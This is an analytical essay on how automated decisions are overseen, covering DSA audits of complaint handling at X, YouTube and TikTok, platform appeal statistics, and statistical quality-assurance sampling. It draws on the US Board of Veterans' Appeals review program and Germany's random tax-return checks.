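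The DSA requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year. By 2025 this duty covered 23 platforms and two search engines (KPMG, *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark*). The first 19 reports came out at the end of 2024 (DSA Observatory, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, 2025). The auditor gives a positive, positive with comments, or negative conclusion for each obligation. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform can fail its audit even if the conclusion on its complaint handling is positive.

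### X's two audits

The consultancy FTI conducted the first audit of X, which covered the year to August 2024. In X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), FTI gave a positive conclusion on Article 20(6). It wrote that an agent reviews and decides each appeal and one or more peers corroborate the decision. Overturned cases go back to the agents at weekly calibration meetings, which are meant to make decisions more consistent.

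FTI based this conclusion on written answers, internal documents and interviews, and did not report reviewing a sample of appeals. These sources are reasonable evidence that X had a procedure, but weak evidence that its agents followed it.

FTI also described the procedure in two ways. Its summary mentions additional peer review "for overturned cases", which could mean that a second person reviews a case only when the first agent sides with the user. If so, an agent who wants to avoid that review has a reason to reject the complaint. The weekly meetings would not correct for this, because a wrongful rejection that nobody overturned would never come up.

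FTI did not define "appropriately qualified". It accepted that X used trained agents and employees, and noted that X's transparency report described their competence. In the same audit, FTI criticized X's transparency reporting for lacking detail on moderators' qualifications and linguistic expertise. Reporting without that detail does not seem to support a finding that the staff were qualified.

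The most serious gap concerned Article 20(4), which requires platforms to handle complaints diligently and without discrimination or arbitrariness. FTI asked for a list of the terms and regional legal policies that agents apply to reported content. X refused, citing legal privilege, and FTI wrote that it therefore could not confirm that the process met those standards. FTI also learned that X handles complaints from high-profile accounts separately, but X would not let it see the policies for doing so. Even if a qualified person decided every complaint at X, the decisions could still be arbitrary, so a positive conclusion on Article 20(6) gives much less assurance without this information.

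The accounting firm BDO audited X for August 2024 to June 2025. It inspected decisions from the complaint-handling system and concluded that a qualified staff member had made each one. This is the clearest statement in the three audits that people decided individual complaints. But the published version of the audit does not show how many decisions BDO inspected or what made the staff qualified. The finding also covers only the inspected decisions.

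### YouTube's audit

EY, another accounting firm, audited YouTube for the nine months to May 2024 and also reached a positive conclusion on Article 20(6). According to Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), EY interviewed managers, read the internal policy on appeals and followed the process from start to finish. It then checked the job titles or descriptions of the people who reviewed a sample of appeals, and whether those people were on the dedicated appeals team.

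This shows that people were assigned to the sampled appeals, but not how long they spent on each one, whether they read the user's explanation, or how often they disagreed with the software. Doctors at Cigna would also have passed a check of their job titles, even though they rejected insurance claims in an average of 1.2 seconds.

EY did not give the size of this sample, but it published its general rules for sample sizes. The minimum for a large number of cases is 25. When EY tests outcomes directly instead of relying on a company's internal controls, as it did here, it either enlarges the sample, for example to 60, or does additional work. EY also would not count a projected error of up to 5 percent against the company.

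If EY drew 60 appeals at random and found that a qualified person had reviewed every one, it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 5 percent of all appeals lacked such a reviewer. With 25 appeals, the limit would be about 11 percent. A sample of 60 is therefore adequate for EY's purpose, although 5 percent of the roughly 7 million complaints that YouTube handled in the second half of 2025 would be about 350,000 complaints. Because EY was checking who the reviewers were, a sample of any size would not measure how many complaints they decided correctly.

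Neither EY nor YouTube defined "appropriately qualified staff" or "not solely on the basis of automated means", though YouTube defined many other terms in the DSA. For instance, it took telling users about a decision "without undue delay" to mean usually within one business day. Google and X were each responsible for interpreting their own obligations. EY explains that its professional standards prohibit auditors from developing their own criteria, so they can only assess the criteria a company supplies. When the company supplies none, as with Article 20(6), the auditor can only repeat the law's wording and look for something that plausibly fits it. DSA Observatory counts the publication of companies' benchmarks among the few useful disclosures of the first round, which seems right, since outsiders can dispute a published definition.

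### Provisions under investigation

BDO declined to judge ten provisions because the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, had opened formal proceedings against X over them. BDO argued that it did not have enough documentation of the Commission's reasons and criteria to design its tests. It therefore gave a negative overall opinion, and said the opinion would otherwise have been positive with comments.

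This is a poor reason not to test a platform, because an auditor can compare what the company does with what the law requires without knowing what the Commission suspects. FTI had reached conclusions on several of the same provisions a year earlier, including those on deceptive design and X's advertising archive. An independent check is most useful where there is already some reason to suspect a breach, though BDO's caution is understandable, since it might have approved something the Commission then found illegal.

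The ten provisions include the duty to process reports of illegal content diligently and without arbitrariness, but not Article 20. FTI had also been unable to assess that duty for lack of evidence, so in two annual audits, no auditor established whether X handled those reports properly. Many of the decisions that users later complain about begin with such a report.

### Forty-five million complaints

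Platforms now publish complaint statistics in a standard format. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a personal blog post by Maynard, adds up the figures that very large platforms reported for the second half of 2025. The platforms decided about 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of their original decisions, or 39.1 percent. One person compiled these totals from the companies' self-reported figures, so they are best treated as approximate.

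The average conceals very large differences between services:

| Service | Complaints, July–December 2025 | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | not disclosed |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

The total of 45.3 million leaves out Google Search, which reported no outcomes. Maynard also warns that services define a complaint differently, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

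Maynard is too generous in calling the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA provides to a self-graded error rate, since users choose which decisions to contest and a reviewer who reverses one may be wrong too. A low rate like YouTube's could mean that the platform's original decisions are good, that its users file many hopeless complaints, or that its reviewers defer to the software. SHEIN's rate may be high because its software removes legitimate listings, or because sellers send in missing information after a removal that may have been correct on the evidence available at the time.

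TikTok reported removing about 112 million items in the same half-year, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Automated systems acted on 93.8 percent of the violating content without prior human review, and TikTok said that 97.6 percent of those automated decisions were later confirmed as accurate. If that figure is right, about 2.5 million automated removals were mistaken. Yet TikTok's reversal rate implies that it changed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints.

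The two figures don't necessarily contradict each other, because users can also complain about closed accounts, restricted visibility and reports that TikTok declined to act on, and some reversals were only partial. But an outsider cannot tell from these numbers whether TikTok gets 2 percent of its removals wrong or 10 percent. If TikTok measured the accuracy of its automated decisions by counting a removal as correct whenever nobody successfully contested it, the 97.6 percent figure would leave out the same errors as the complaint figures.

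YouTube's figures are also harder to interpret because the DSA lets platforms stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. Platforms imposed about 1.65 million such suspensions in the half-year, and by Maynard's count YouTube imposed 1.52 million of them. In its 2024 audit, Google defined a manifestly unfounded complaint as one submitted without fixing the violations related to the suspended account. Read literally, this includes a complaint from an advertiser who insists that there was no violation to fix. For advertisements, YouTube would stop processing an account's complaints for a week after three unfounded ones. If YouTube still used that definition in 2025, some people with good objections may have been unable to make them, and their cases would not be counted as reversals.

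### The few who go further

Users submitted 14,989 disputes to out-of-court bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The bodies decided 7,770 disputes, 6,641 of them (85.5 percent) against the platform.

The 85 percent figure covers only people who persisted with a dispute, and they probably had unusually strong cases or unusually large losses. It therefore does not show how often platforms are wrong when they reject a complaint. Platforms upheld their original decisions in about 27.6 million complaints. Even if every dispute had come from that group, the 6,641 that platforms lost would amount to only 0.02 percent of it, and nobody knows how the rest would have fared. The figure does give some reason to doubt the internal reviewers, who had presumably seen and rejected many of the same cases. An outside body would need to hear a random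 sample of rejected complaints to show how common such mistakes are.

Use of these bodies also seems to vary between platforms. BDO planned to test how X handled out-of-court disputes, but there were none between August 2024 and June 2025, so it checked only whether X had a process ready. Users who lose a complaint at X have the same right to go to an outside body as users of any other platform, but the right had no visible effect on X's decisions in that period.

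### How many reviewers it would take

Griffin and Stallman, following Evelyn Douek, considered it impractical for people to review every contested decision. The complaint figures can be used to test this. Assuming a reviewer spends 800 hours on complaints in half a year, which leaves time for leave, training and breaks, the total number of reviewers the platforms would need is the number of complaints times the hours spent on each, divided by 800.

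| Time per complaint | Reviewers for 45.3 million complaints | Reviewers with Google Search included |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 470 | 660 |
| 2 minutes | 1,900 | 2,600 |
| 10 minutes | 9,400 | 13,200 |

Facebook alone had about 15,000 moderators worldwide when Griffin and Stallman wrote. Spending two minutes on each complaint would take about an eighth as many people across all the very large platforms that disclosed outcomes. Spending ten minutes would be expensive but hardly impossible for companies of this size. TikTok, which has the most complaints of any platform with known outcomes, would need about 640 people at two minutes per complaint and 3,200 at ten.

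The true numbers would be higher. The EU has 24 official languages, and idle Danish-language reviewers can't help with a surge of complaints in Polish. Having a second person corroborate each decision, as FTI described at X, could double the review time. Better review might also attract more complaints, because people are more likely to object when they expect someone to read their complaint. The numbers also exclude complaints from outside the EU, although a company could limit review to users who have a legal right to it.

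Even with generous allowances for these costs, human review of every complaint looks affordable at two minutes each but expensive at ten. Reviewing the original decisions as well would take far more people. At two minutes each, TikTok's 112 million removals alone would occupy about 4,700 people. Because the numbers alone don't rule out reviewing every complaint, the case for systemic oversight of complaints depends on the claim that people reviewing them at an affordable speed would do it badly, or that the money would do more good elsewhere.

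The first claim is somewhat persuasive for the fastest reviews in the table. Thirty seconds may be enough to see that a photograph shows a breast cancer symptom and not pornography, but it is very little time to read an explanation, look at the context of a post and check a rule. Hurried reviewers also tend to defer to the software. At 1.2 seconds per complaint, the average review time for Cigna's doctors, 19 people could review all 45.3 million complaints in the half-year. A platform that employed those 19 people under suitable job titles could truthfully report that staff had decided every complaint.

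Platforms can spend more time on some complaints than on others. If one complaint in twenty received ten minutes and the rest received one minute, about 1,400 reviewers would be enough. People who lose an account would get the closer attention that Griffin and Stallman want for them, and a person would still look at complaints about hidden comments. The platform would have to identify the serious cases reliably, but it already knows which complaints concern an account.

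### What the Commission has done

The Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not given users DSA-compliant mechanisms to report illegal content and to challenge moderation decisions, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Press coverage collected in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2025), dated October 24, 2025, focused on the Commission's view that Facebook and Instagram had added unnecessary steps to reporting illegal content.

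A preliminary finding isn't a final decision, and the company can contest it, but this one contrasts with the results of Meta's first audit. Meta (2024) emphasized that more than 90 percent of the audit's conclusions showed full compliance and that none was adverse. The audit covered an earlier period, and the remaining conclusions may have included some about complaints. Still, the contrast is a reason not to treat a good audit as proof that users can complain effectively.

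Users also need to know why a platform acted against them before they can contest it. GFF, a German civil rights organization, filed a complaint under the DSA arguing that TikTok users often cannot tell why their account was suspended or which rule a post broke. GFF alleged that when users ask, TikTok frequently gives no fuller explanation or answers only after a long delay. If these allegations are true, complaint reviewers lose some of their main advantage over the software, which is that users can give them context. A user who doesn't know that TikTok took her joke for a threat can't explain that it was a joke. Adding reviewers or better auditing their qualifications would not solve this.

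The Commission has shown little interest in setting staffing levels. *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, a reply to a European Parliament question about changes at TikTok, states that the DSA does not prescribe any specific rules about the resources for content moderation. Cutting moderators therefore does not by itself breach the DSA. Virkkunen added that qualified staff should ensure fair and unbiased decision-making in complaint-handling systems. This is compatible with staff either deciding each complaint or supervising the system that does.

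The Commission could learn a lot about Article 20(6) without choosing between the two. It could ask each platform how many complaints a person opened before deciding them, how long that person spent, and how often a second reviewer who had not seen the first decision agreed with it. FTI, BDO and EY reported none of these figures in their findings on Article 20(6).

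## How a decision process is overseen through samples and corrections

Griffin and Stallman want experts to review representative samples of moderation decisions and correct the system that produces them. Some American benefit agencies have used this approach since the 1970s, calling it quality assurance. The Administrative Conference of the United States advises federal agencies on procedure. Its 2021 recommendation, *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, describes quality assurance as a way to detect and remedy problems both in individual cases and in a program as a whole.

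Staff oversee the process in a repeating cycle. They define what counts as an error, draw a sample of decisions and have qualified people judge them. This gives the organization an error rate to publish but helps almost nobody outside the sample, so staff then look for the cause of the errors, change the rule, data or threshold responsible, and reopen past decisions that the same fault affected. Then they sample again to see whether the error rate has fallen.

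### Judging the sample

The Social Security Administration, which decides disability claims, defines a good decision as one that is factually accurate, procedurally correct, supported by the record and consistent with policy. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a draft report behind the ACUS recommendation, note that someone who reaches the right result for the wrong reason may get the next case wrong, which is a reason to look beyond the outcome. The definition should also cover what the software fails to do, since a platform that samples only removed posts, for example, will miss the forbidden posts its software left up.

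The team then draws decisions at random from a complete list that includes those nobody contested. Ho and his co-authors want reviewers who have long experience of the work, the respect of their peers and enough independence to criticize. Such people are hard to find, because outsiders, though more independent, know less about the work, and insiders may be grading a friend or their own boss. Reviewers also need time. At the Social Security Administration, productivity targets made it difficult for quality staff to carry out their reviews.

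Reviewers should give their own answer before they see the machine's. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong. An auditor who knows that the software removed a post may be influenced in the same way and overlook some of the software's mistakes. The team can hide the machine's answer by mixing removed posts with posts the software left up, or by deleting the score and the outcome from a loan file.

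At least two people should judge part of the sample independently, because some apparent errors are disagreements about the rule. In 2023, two Meta reviewers disagreed about a video in which a Pakistani politician called for public officials to be hanged. Specialists at the company decided it could stay up, and the Oversight Board later agreed.

High overall agreement can hide this problem. Suppose two reviewers each judge the same 1,825 decisions, each calls 5 percent of them wrong, and they agree on 95 percent. Each has found about 91 errors, but only about 46 are the same, so each reviewer rejects half of the errors the other found. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and here it is about 0.47. With agreement that low, the team should clarify its definition of an error before concluding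 that the software is at fault.

### Finding the cause

Errors that look alike can need different repairs. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes several faults that arise when programmers turn a written policy into software. They may make a mistake in the code or settle the meaning of a vague policy themselves. The form may also have no place for the decisive fact. In one system that assessed whether ill people qualified for a state-provided caregiver, an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee.

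The form has to change in the amputee's case, because correcting the code would not help. If the inputs are wrong, as they were for some of the risk scores in Allegheny County, engineers have to repair the data. If most wrongful removals have scores just above the cutoff, raising the threshold will prevent many of them but will also leave more forbidden posts up. The people who apply the rules may also be at fault. The Social Security Administration uses charts called heat maps to see whether one judge keeps making an error or many judges make it. When many did, the agency sometimes found that its own policy was ambiguous and clarified it.

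Once staff know the cause of an error, they can search for other decisions it affected, since correcting the system alone helps only future applicants. They can do this only if the organization has kept the inputs, software version and outcome for each decision. They can then rerun the affected cases through the corrected system, or have people decide them, and notify anyone whose result changes.

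A named senior official also needs the authority to pause the system while engineers look for the cause. The official should work for the organization that uses the system, because that organization answers for the decisions even if a vendor wrote the software. She should not be the manager whose performance is judged by how many cases the system closes. The head of the review team should also be able to order a temporary pause without the official's approval if the error rate passes a limit the two of them set in advance, so that the team is not as powerless as Ofqual's advisory group.

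An organization can pause automated decisions for just one rule or one language, but it needs a plan for the cases that keep arriving. A benefits agency might continue payments until a person can look at the file. A platform has a harder choice, because pausing the removal of violent threats leaves them online.

### A million decisions

Suppose a system makes a million decisions a year and 5 percent of them, or 50,000, are wrong. The number of decisions that the team needs to sample is

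n = z²p(1 − p) / e²

where p is the expected error rate, e is the margin of error the team will accept, and z depends on how confident it wants to be. For 95 percent confidence, z is 1.96. To estimate a 5 percent error rate to within one percentage point, the team needs 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,825 decisions. If the team has no idea what the error rate is, it can use 50 percent for p, the most demanding value, and would need 9,604.

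The total number of decisions doesn't appear in the formula because it hardly matters once it is much larger than the sample. A system that makes ten million decisions still needs a sample of about 1,825, so large organizations need to review only a small share of their decisions. If each decision takes a reviewer 20 minutes, the whole sample takes about 610 hours, or double that with two reviewers for every case.

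The sample will contain about 91 wrong decisions, which the organization can correct directly. The other 49,909 people with wrong decisions benefit from the audit only if the team finds what went wrong and reopens their cases.

Suppose the team traces 30 of the 91 errors to one fault, such as a program that misreads a certain kind of payslip. That fault probably accounts for about 16,400 wrong decisions among the million, give or take about 6,000. If engineers can identify every case with that kind of payslip, they can reopen them all and correct about 180 times as many errors as the reviewers found. If each of the remaining 61 errors has a different cause, the team can do much less about similar errors elsewhere, because finding a clerk's typing mistake in one file doesn't help them find the next one.

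After the repair, the error rate should fall from 5 percent to about 3.4 percent. A second sample of the same size would probably detect a change that large, but smaller improvements are difficult to confirm. The team would need about 28,000 decisions in each sample to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 5 to 4.5 percent. If an organization reports a half-point improvement from two samples of 1,825, the difference may be due to chance.

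### Small groups and samples without errors

The overall error rate can be acceptable even when the rate for a small group is very high. Suppose 5,000 of the million cases (0.5 percent) are in a language that the software handles badly, and it decides 20 percent of them, or 1,000, wrongly. The sample of 1,825 will contain about nine of these cases and about two of the errors, far too few to estimate the group's error rate. If it contains exactly nine, there is a 13 percent chance that none of them is wrong.

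Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the cases into groups and drawing a separate random sample from each. The team could draw 400 cases in this language and 1,425 in the others, keeping the total at 1,825.

| | Simple random sample | Stratified sample |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the small language group | about 9 | 400 |
| Errors found in that group | about 2 | about 80 |
| Margin for the group's error rate | too few cases for a useful estimate | about 4 points |
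| Margin for the overall error rate | 1 point | about 1.1 points |

The team learns a lot about the small group and loses very little precision overall. It has to weight the results when it combines them, because it deliberately drew more than a proportional share of cases from one group. If it divided the roughly 150 errors by 1,825, it would report an error rate of 8.2 percent instead of 5.

Stratified sampling works only for groups that someone thought of beforehand and can identify in the records. If the software fails on people with two surnames and nobody has considered that, the team won't sample them separately. Complaints may suggest which groups to examine.

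A sample with no errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of drawing n correct decisions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 decisions without an error, the team can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent, which could still mean up to about 10,000 wrong decisions in a million. The rule is rough for very small samples, so the equation should be solved exactly. Nine correct decisions in the small language group would then be compatible with an error rate of up to 28 percent.

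### Why complaints cannot replace the sample

People seldom complain about wrong decisions in their favor. An agency that relied on appeals would therefore hear almost nothing about benefits it had granted by mistake, and a platform would hear little from users whose forbidden posts it had left up. Many people with reason to complain lack money or a lawyer, or do not know that they can complain. Ho and colleagues add that whether the government detains an immigrant affects whether he appeals, regardless of how flawed the order against him is.

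In a study of veterans' claims, errors were about as common among decisions that nobody appealed as among all decisions, so the absence of an appeal was not a sign that the decision was right. Appeals can also take years, by which time the agency may have changed its rules or its software.

If complaints suddenly increase, such as when 400 people object to the same kind of refusal in one week, staff should investigate at once rather than wait for the next random sample.

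### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Random sampling is good at measuring errors but inefficient at finding them, since 95 percent of the decisions reviewers see in the example are correct. Triage by confidence is meant to send reviewers the cases where errors are more likely. The software scores how likely each answer is to be right, decides the cases with high scores, and passes the rest to a person. The EDPS suggests this for welfare claims in which the claimant's income records conflict with the income she declared.

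This can make a large difference even if the reviewers are mediocre. The reviewers in the earlier hypothetical catch 40 percent of the errors and wrongly reverse 2 percent of the correct decisions. If they review all million decisions, they reduce the errors from 50,000 to 49,000. If they review only the 50,000 decisions with the lowest confidence scores, and half of all the errors are among them, they reduce the errors to 40,500, removing more than nine times as many with one twentieth of the work.

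The result depends on the scores being informative. About 90 percent of the decisions that the software scores at 90 percent confidence should be correct, and the only way to check is to review a random sample of them. German tax law requires a random selection of returns for a similar reason, in addition to the returns that software flags as risky.

Some of the worst errors come with high confidence or no warning. In 2016 a Tesla in autopilot mode failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. A system that doesn't detect the truck won't report low confidence about it. The EDPS notes that even when software detects uncertainty, it may not hand the case to a person unless its designers built in a way to do so.

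In conditional delegation, people use their knowledge of where the software works to write rules in advance for the kinds of cases in which they trust its answer, instead of reviewing each doubtful case. Lai, Carton and colleagues proposed this in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) and tested it in a randomized experiment on content moderation. Participants wrote rules for when to trust a model that judged online comments. One set of comments resembled the model's training data and another did not. The results suggested that such rules could improve on the model working alone.

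A moderator might let the software remove comments that contain certain slurs, but not comments about breast cancer. She makes that judgment once, and it applies to thousands of comments. The rule can become outdated as people start to quote a slur, joke with it or reclaim it, so the team has to keep sampling both the comments it has delegated to the software and those it has kept for people.

Workshops reported by Faas and colleagues in 2025 and a 2026 paper on approval fatigue by Mitchell and colleagues also support asking people about fewer cases. Neither group tested whether triage or delegation reduces errors over several years, so an organization that adopts either still has to measure the result.

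### Mashaw and the management of benefit claims

In the 1970s the American legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued that fairness in a large benefits program depends on how well the agency manages its decisions. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) had instead given welfare recipients rights such as notice and a hearing before an agency could cut off their benefits. That approach relies on recipients to keep decisions accurate by contesting them. Mashaw objected that many people can't or don't use their rights, and emphasized the design, supervision and continuous improvement of the system instead.

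Mashaw also made the case for sampling in a report for ACUS, which recommended statistical quality assurance in 1973. As Ho and colleagues summarize it, sampling is cheaper than reviewing everything and helps an agency tell systematic errors from random ones. More surprisingly, Mashaw argued that an agency that reviews every case is under less pressure to improve its system, because it is already correcting the errors one at a time. The hotline workers in Allegheny County are an example, since they worked around wrong scores but apparently didn't discover the glitch that caused them.

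The argument for sampling assumes that an agency will fix the system when it finds a pattern of errors. If it doesn't, sampling is worse than reviewing every case, because wrong decisions outside the sample go uncorrected and the system keeps making the same errors.

*The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) revives Mashaw's argument and applies it to American state courts. In most civil cases there, a bank, debt buyer, landlord or government agency, nearly always with a lawyer, now faces a person without one. Many of these defendants never appear, so the court never hears their side. The article proposes that courts monitor their own errors and redesign their procedures, and that judges draw out the relevant facts from people who represent themselves.

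Marcus and colleagues would add these duties to the existing right to a hearing. They find some support in *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), which concerned a father facing jail for unpaid child support. The Supreme Court held that he had no automatic right to a lawyer, but that the state had to provide substitute safeguards. The ruling supports their view that judges should ask questions and courts should help people understand the proceedings, but it gives less support to a constitutional duty to measure error rates.

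### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

The best test of quality assurance comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals from American veterans whose benefit claims were denied. For nearly 15 years, staff attorneys reviewed a random 5 to 10 percent of the judges' draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The program was meant to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that courts sent back.

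Because the Board chose the drafts at random, the reviewed and unreviewed cases were alike except for the review, so comparing their later outcomes could show its effect. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, using records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. They found that the review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the appeals succeeded.

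The Board told Congress and the public that between 91 and 95 percent of its decisions were accurate. But among decisions in which the reviewers had found no error, nearly three-quarters of those that veterans appealed were sent back, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Ho works. This suggests that the reviewers used a very lenient definition of error. It does not mean that three-quarters of all the decisions they approved were wrong, because veterans probably appealed the weaker ones.

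*Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, argues that the program failed largely by design and concludes that the Board used it to satisfy Congress with the appearance of accuracy. A reviewer who found more errors could help more veterans, but she also lowered the accuracy rate that the Board reported. David Ames had been in charge of the reviewers, which might have made him a harsh critic of the program, but the comparison between reviewed and unreviewed cases does not depend on his opinion.

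The comparison also could not detect any improvement that systemic oversight made across all cases. If the reviewers had found a common mistake and trained every judge to avoid it, reviewed and unreviewed cases would have improved equally. The study is therefore strong evidence that the review did not improve the drafts in the sample, but weaker evidence about whether it improved the Board's work in general.

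Later evidence suggests that the Board did little to turn errors into general improvements. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023) presents findings from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In fiscal year 2022, the Board's attorneys reviewed 1,779 drafts under a new appeals procedure and found errors in 144. The sample was a sensible size, close to the 1,825 in the example above. From it, GAO estimated that between 1,620 and 2,220 of the 23,529 decisions under that procedure may have contained errors.

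The problems lay in how the Board handled errors after sampling. The attorneys counted only errors they considered "undebatable", and they told the judge about an error only if most of the team and its chief agreed. The judge could ignore what they reported, and the Board did not record whether she did. The Board also had not systematically studied why errors occurred. In cases under the new procedure, the most common error was sending a claim back to the benefits office unnecessarily. Officials suspected that judges were applying rules from the old procedure because they thought this helped veterans, but the officials had not formally studied it. Mistakes about which issues the Board could decide fell from about 20 percent of all errors to 4 percent, and officials did not know why.

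One official calculated the accuracy rate and nobody checked it. The Board had also lost the original error data for two of the four years that GAO examined, so GAO could not verify the rates the Board had reported for those years.

The Board replied that court outcomes are a poor measure of its accuracy. Most returned cases come back because lawyers for both sides agree that the Board did not explain its decision well enough, and the court reverses only one or two dozen decisions a year out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals. This is a reasonable objection to counting every returned case as a wrong result. But a veteran whose case comes back still has to wait for another decision, and quality assurance should reduce recurring faults such as inadequate explanations.

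By July 2025, according to the status notes on GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), the Board had adopted written procedures for the calculation, assigned a second official to check it, and introduced a form on which judges report whether they will correct an error. Most judges say they will. As of March 2025, GAO was still waiting for a written plan to study the causes of errors.

### Who chooses the sample

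A company could also use an audit to make itself look good, and it has more freedom to do so than a public agency that answers to Congress. It might sample an easy month, count only indisputable errors or leave out a difficult language because it lacks reviewers. If the company in the example left out the language with the 20 percent error rate, its overall rate would fall only from 5 percent to 4.9, but the audit would miss the 1,000 wrong decisions in that language.

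Public agencies have also chosen samples in ways that favored one result. In the early 1980s, the Social Security Administration initially selected judges for review because they were especially likely to grant benefits. An agency that reviews only generous judges will find benefits that were wrongly granted but miss those that were wrongly refused. The program led to litigation and a political reaction that ended it.

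A company could answer part of this objection by publishing a protocol before it draws the sample. The protocol would state which decisions can be sampled, how staff select them, what counts as an error, who judges the cases and how the judges settle disagreements. The company would then have to report any departure from the protocol. If it changed its definition of an error, it could apply both the old and new definitions to the same sample for one round, so that outsiders could tell a real improvement from the effect of a more lenient definition. It could do all this without revealing the exact scores at which its software removes a post, which spammers could exploit.

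A protocol does not prove that the company followed it. Outsiders also need access to the full list of decisions, because someone who receives only the company's sample can't see what it left out. With that list, they could draw their own sample and recheck some of the decisions that the company's reviewers approved. The records contain private information, so a company might reasonably insist that vetted researchers work inside its own systems. The veterans study shows how much this access matters, since it used data that outside researchers had never had before, along with internal records obtained under freedom of information law.

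Ames and colleagues do not think that either courts or agency managers can solve the problem alone, so they recommend combining outside intervention, oversight by people with a stake in the decisions, and internal management. An outside body needs some power to enforce its recommendations. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) reported that the veterans department did not systematically measure how much its adjudicators' decisions varied, although the department accepted that equally competent adjudicators could reach different decisions on the same evidence. In 2023, GAO recommended that the Board study how to evaluate the consistency of its judges' decisions. The Board refused, citing the judges' independence, and the recommendation was still open in March 2025.

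## Laws that require oversight of the whole system

A law can require an agency to study its own decisions, whereas an outside auditor such as the Government Accountability Office can only recommend it. Germany, Finland and the EU have laws that let software make or shape decisions about people as long as someone supervises the system, and Canada's government imposes similar rules on its own departments. The German and Finnish laws also make solely automated decisions permissible under Article 22 of the GDPR, which allows such decisions if a national law authorizes them with suitable safeguards.

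### Germany's random tax returns

A German tax office can assess someone's income tax without any official reading the return. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the court of audit in the state of Rhineland-Palatinate (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz), describes the procedure. A software filter checks the return for signs that the state might lose tax, such as a type of income the person has never declared before or a figure far from last year's. If it finds none, the office can issue the assessment electronically. Otherwise, it lists them in notes, and officials normally deal only with those points.

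The legal basis is section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code, part of a reform that took effect on January 1, 2017. It sets four minimum conditions for the software, which it calls a "risk management system." Officials must comprehensively review a sufficient number of randomly chosen returns, review the returns that the software flags, and be able to select others themselves. The authorities must also check regularly whether the system is meeting its objectives. These conditions follow the 2017 wording, which LawEuro's *I. General. 3rd Subchapter. Taxation principles, evidence* reproduces in English. Germany reissued the code in January 2025 and last amended it in February 2026, according to Omnilex's *Abgabenordnung (AO)* (1976), so anyone relying on the exact words should check the current German version.

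The conditions make up for one another's weaknesses. The filter catches the risks its designers thought of, and an official who knows the local economy may catch a few more. Only checking randomly selected returns can reveal a type of mistake that nobody suspected. The regular reviews are supposed to use what officials find to improve the filter's rules. American benefit agencies use roughly the same cycle of sampling and correction, which they call quality assurance.

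The section does not specify how many returns are sufficient. Rhineland-Palatinate required 3 percent, then cut this to 2 percent from the 2018 tax year to match the other states. Its offices handle more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, so 2 percent is about 26,000, far more than the 1,825 decisions needed to estimate a 5 percent error rate to within one percentage point.

Each state's highest tax authority sets the details of the filter in consultation with the Federal Ministry of Finance, and working groups of federal and state officials evaluate it. The authorities must keep the details secret if publishing them could endanger consistent and lawful taxation. This is reasonable for the thresholds, since people who knew them could claim expenses just below the limit. But secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the filter works.

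Section 88(5) gives the taxpayer no right to have an official read her return, but she can seek human review in two other ways. If she writes in the return's field for additional explanations, section 155(4) of the code treats that as a reason for an official to handle the matter. She can also object to the assessment afterwards, and the office must then examine the case afresh. The explanation field is an unusually easy way to find the people whom a standard form doesn't fit, because they identify themselves before the software decides.

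### What the auditors found

In Rhineland-Palatinate, officials did not comprehensively review the randomly selected returns. The state's auditors examined 1,164 income tax assessments, including 488 from the random selection, and found defects in the handling of 293 of the random ones, or 60 percent. Officials had reviewed the random returns no more thoroughly than returns where they only had to clear particular notes. German taxpayers mostly keep their receipts unless the tax office asks for them, so a comprehensive review should often involve asking, but officials had made inquiries in only one case in five. They had also not checked doubtful figures for how far people lived from work or how many days they had commuted.

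The 60 percent includes missing inquiries as well as wrong results, so it is not an error rate. The amounts misassessed give a better idea of the harm. The offices had charged more than €184,000 too little on these returns and almost €9,000 too much. Taxpayers who had paid too little had no reason to object, so complaints could have revealed at most about 5 percent of the misassessed money. This is a good argument for requiring a random sample, even though the officials who examined this one missed the mistakes.

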